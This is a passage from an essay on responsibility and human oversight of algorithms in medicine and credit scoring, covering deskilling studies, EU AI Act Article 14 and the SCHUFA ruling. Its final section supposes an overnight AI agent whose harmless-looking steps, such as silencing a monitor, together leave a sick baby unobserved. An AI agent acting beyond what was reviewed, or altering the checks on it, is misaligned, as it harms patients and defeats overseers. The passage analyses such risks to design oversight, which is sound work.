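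Five people at one dairy are too few to show how observers judge in general. Douer and Meyer (2020) tested this with 30 pairs of engineering students in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. One student in each pair used an alert system to help sort items into intact and defective, while the other watched. With an accurate system, observers rated the user's contribution at 3.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with the users' own rating of 2.5. With a poor system, observers gave users slightly less credit than users gave themselves, and across both systems the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The experiment suggests that observers overrate the user's share when the machine is good because they don't allow enough for how good it is.

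The users also relied too little on the accurate system. By Douer and Meyer's measure, their share should have been 12%, but it was 49%.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that automation had made him less able to avoid the crash. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, offers a possible explanation. In three studies with 628 people, blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether the agent was a human or a machine. The dairy's managers may have understood how little the operator could add and still believed that operators ought to check. If so, figures on how much he contributed to the outcome wouldn't change their minds, and the dairy would have to settle what it expects of operators.

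### Small influence, large responsibility

A small causal share is sometimes a good defence. The sensor was faulty and the dairy operator acted sensibly, so blaming him would make him a moral crumple zone, a person held responsible for a machine's failure. But a small share isn't always a defence, because it is an average over many cases and doesn't settle whether someone is responsible in a particular one.

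A guard admits everyone with a valid pass, so on an ordinary day he has almost no influence on who enters the building. One morning a man with a valid pass arrives carrying a can of petrol and shouting threats, and the guard lets him in. It would be absurd for the guard to plead that his average share of causal responsibility is close to zero, because cases like this are the reason the building has a guard.

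A physician who follows 99% of an algorithm's recommendations may be in the same position. Her share is only 0.08, but if she sees that the sensor is loose and orders the drug anyway, she had both the ability and a reason to prevent the harm. Omar's share is also small, because he chose to make it small. He can answer for that choice, just as the hospital can answer for installing an alarm with a known error rate.

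So the measure is better for assessing jobs than people. If a hospital finds that its physicians' share is close to zero, it should not tell parents that the physicians are a safeguard, and it should ask whether they have any information that could lead them to disagree with the alarm.

### When an authority's word replaces your own reasons

Some philosophers think a person who defers to a better judge is right to have little influence of her own. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a legitimate authority's instruction replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise have weighed, rather than being added to them. The authority is legitimate if she acts on her reasons better by following it than by working things out alone. Linda Zagzebski extended this view to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). If I have good grounds to think someone is more likely than I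 am to reach the truth, the fact that she believes something should replace my own reasons for and against it.

This is called *pre-emption*, and the argument for it is that it gives better results. A physician who is right 85% of the time gains nothing by mixing her hunches with the output of an algorithm that is right 95% of the time, unless she can tell when the algorithm is likely to be wrong. Pre-emption also prevents double counting, such as raising the alarm's estimate because the baby has a fever when the alarm has already used the baby's temperature.

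Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people defenceless when an authority goes badly wrong. If the authority's word has replaced all of a follower's own reasons, he has no basis for recognising that an instruction is monstrous. Lackey recommends treating experts as advisers, whose opinions people weigh with their other evidence.

Raz's partial answer was that some mistakes are clear even to people who haven't redone the work. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. Anyone can see that this total is wrong, even though the error may be tiny, whereas a total that is out by thousands may look normal. A follower could therefore reject clear mistakes and defer about everything else. If the alarm doesn't go off for a baby with a high fever and collapsing blood pressure, the physician can see that something is wrong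 without repeating the alarm's calculation.

But this protects people only from clear mistakes, and the worst ones may not be clear. It also requires the physician to keep checking the fever and the blood pressure, and she may stop if she thinks the alarm has replaced them.

A narrower form of pre-emption, in which an algorithm's output can replace only the evidence the algorithm has used, avoids much of the difficulty. The sepsis alarm doesn't measure a baby's colour or how well she feeds, so the nurse's observations of these still count in full. So does evidence about the alarm itself, such as a loose sensor. Physicians can apply this rule to an opaque algorithm because they can know its inputs without knowing how it combines them.

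### Disagreeing with an algorithm

A physician has to decide what to do when her judgement conflicts with an algorithm's output. In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2020), Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens compare this to a disagreement between peers, two people who are equally competent and have the same evidence. But a physician can't compare reasons with an opaque algorithm to find the mistake, as peers can with each other, so she may have no good way to tell whether she or the algorithm is wrong.

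Grote and Berens worry that a clinician will defer to an algorithm for the bad reason that deferring is easier to defend. If she follows the algorithm and it is wrong, she can point to its record, but if she wrongly overrules it, she has to explain why she ignored a tool that is usually right. A hospital can reduce this pressure by reviewing both kinds of mistake in the same way, though a court might not treat them alike.

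In *Responsibility, Second Opinions and Peer-Disagreement* (2022), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose treating the algorithm as a second opinion. Under their procedure, the physician makes her own diagnosis and can go ahead if the algorithm confirms it, but she must consult another physician if the algorithm's result differs.

The rule's effect on accuracy depends on how often that colleague makes the same mistakes she does. Suppose again that she is right in 85% of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, the algorithm is right in 95%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 1,850 cases, and the colleague's opinion settles each one. If he is also right 85% of the time and his errors are independent of theirs, about 9,650 final answers are correct, compared with 9,500 if she always followed the algorithm. The hospital gains about 150 correct answers from 1,850 consultations. Now suppose the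 colleague is still right 85% of the time overall, but is wrong in half of the cases she gets wrong. Only about 9,180 final answers are correct, so patients would be better off if everyone followed the algorithm.

Physicians with similar training probably make many of the same mistakes, so the rule could easily make diagnoses less accurate. But as Grote and Berens's comparison shows, the rule still has the advantage that the two physicians can exchange reasons. The colleague can ask why she doubts the algorithm, look at the loose sensor and agree that the output is worthless, or tell her that her doubt rests on something the algorithm has already taken into account.

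The procedure also offers no protection when the physician and the algorithm are wrong together, which happens in 75 of the 10,000 cases. That number would be much higher if she saw the output before making her own diagnosis, and her agreement would then mean much less. She has to make her diagnosis first, and she needs enough skill for that to be worth doing.

### Can physicians still overrule the machine?

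People who seldom work without a machine may lose the ability to do so. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found the first direct evidence of this in medicine. They studied endoscopists at four Polish centres who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres began to use an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but only for some examinations. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI before and after this change. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

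The fall of six percentage points has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the endoscopists were not randomly assigned to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the season or a change in the kind of patient could have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed, so the endoscopists may have missed mainly small growths, though the study was too small to be sure.

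A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
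|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the period with AI than before it. The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the AI, but almost none of that gain remained afterwards once the researchers allowed for differences between individual endoscopists. A modest loss of skill is still possible, because the trial had few endoscopists and some of the inexperienced ones did only a handful of examinations in the last period. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another study, by Okumura and colleagues, a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline in that study, but caution that its three years were long enough for endoscopists to improve for other reasons.

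Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may be compatible. When the Polish endoscopists did their unaided examinations, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. People may look less carefully while they are used to having help and recover when it goes away. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI.

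If that is right, the problem is a habit of attention rather than a lost skill. That would be good news for a hospital whose AI breaks down for a month, but less reassuring about the power to overrule, because a physician has to overrule an algorithm while she is using it. Suppose nurses who examine babies when an alarm hasn't sounded catch 100 of the 200 cases it misses. If their detection fell by the same proportion as the Polish endoscopists', about a fifth, they would catch only 79, and the alarm's own record would not change.

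A ward could guard against this by having staff examine some babies each week before seeing the display, and by comparing their findings with later blood cultures. The examinations would keep staff in practice, and the comparisons would indicate whether they could still catch the alarm's mistakes.

### What laws mean by human control

European lawmakers have tried to protect the power to overrule. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

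These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment now in force moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the start date for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The sepsis alarm would probably be in that group, as a medical device.

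Article 14 gives Ruth the means to oversee the alarm but no reason to use them. She could know about automation bias and have a button for rejecting warnings, yet never press it. Showing her cases where the alarm was wrong would probably do more to make her question its warnings.

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), ruling on 7 December 2023 that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. It gave her only a general outline and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. If the Court had accepted that argument, she would have had no way to get a full explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, would not have had to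 tell her.

The Court looked at how much the score influenced the result rather than who signed the refusal letter. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score leads to a refusal almost every time. By Douer and Meyer's measure, a lender that follows the score this closely has a share of responsibility close to zero. The Court didn't set a threshold, so it is unclear whether a lender who departs from the score in one case in ten would still be drawing strongly on it.

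A lender with a careful policy like Omar's may well draw strongly on the score, too. Under *SCHUFA*, its refusals could count as automated even though the lender thought hard about the policy and can defend it. Both can be true because the lender decided how to treat low scores, but no person considered this woman's application. The law gives her a right to have someone do so.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they mostly can't do, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that such policies can make matters worse, because they make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, since a human will supposedly catch the errors, and they let the agency and the vendor blame that human afterwards.

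Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would make them justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could review both. The demand for evidence is his best idea, and it also applies to a private hospital. If the hospital tells parents that physicians check the alarm, it should know how many of the alarm's mistakes those physicians catch. But his criticism doesn't show that oversight is always useless. A nurse who looks for signs the alarm can't measure may catch many of its misses, and the hospital can count how many.

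Politicians still tend to promise human control in general terms. On 30 November 2026, UK prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was mainly concerned with AI that could improve itself without human direction. One of his four proposed safeguards was that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.

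That is a better definition of control than signing an order because it includes noticing the problem, but such control is hard to achieve. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute believes current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

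### Agents that act between reviews

So far, a person has stood between each output and the action, but an AI agent may order a test or change a dose without asking anyone. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many stages, choosing each one based on earlier results.

Suppose an agent runs part of the ward overnight and takes 400 steps, such as reordering supplies, booking scans and adjusting the rate of a drip. Reviewing each step for 30 seconds would take the physician more than three hours, so she would probably end up approving them in bulk, as Ruth does. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the agent will make at least one mistake on about a third of nights.

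A physician could let the agent act and keep the power to stop it. In Douer and Meyer's model, a person who must approve each action can have the same causal share as one who can only veto it, since either way she has the final word. But they say their model ignores time. If a pump delivers a drug two minutes after the agent orders it, a physician with a veto has two minutes to notice the order, understand it and object.

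A more realistic approach is to require approval only for steps that could do serious or irreversible harm. If there are 10 of those a night, she can spend five minutes on each and finish in under an hour. The hospital would then defer as Omar does, under a policy that someone has thought about and can defend.

Such a policy is harder to write for an agent than for an alarm. Omar knows what he is deferring on, because the alarm can only fire or stay silent, and he has a record of how often it is right. An agent can combine steps in ways nobody listed. It might cancel a blood test as a duplicate, move a nurse's visit to even out the workload, and silence a monitor that keeps giving false alarms. Each step looks harmless and would not need approval, but together they could leave a sick baby unobserved for eight hours.

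The hospital could deal with this by limiting results as well as steps. For example, it could require a nurse to see every baby at least once every three hours, and have a separate program call the physician if a visit is late. The agent must not be able to change that program. The physician wouldn't have decided on each of the 400 steps, and it would be misleading to tell the parents that she had. But someone at the hospital would have decided what the agent may do while she is busy with another baby, and could explain that decision to the parents.
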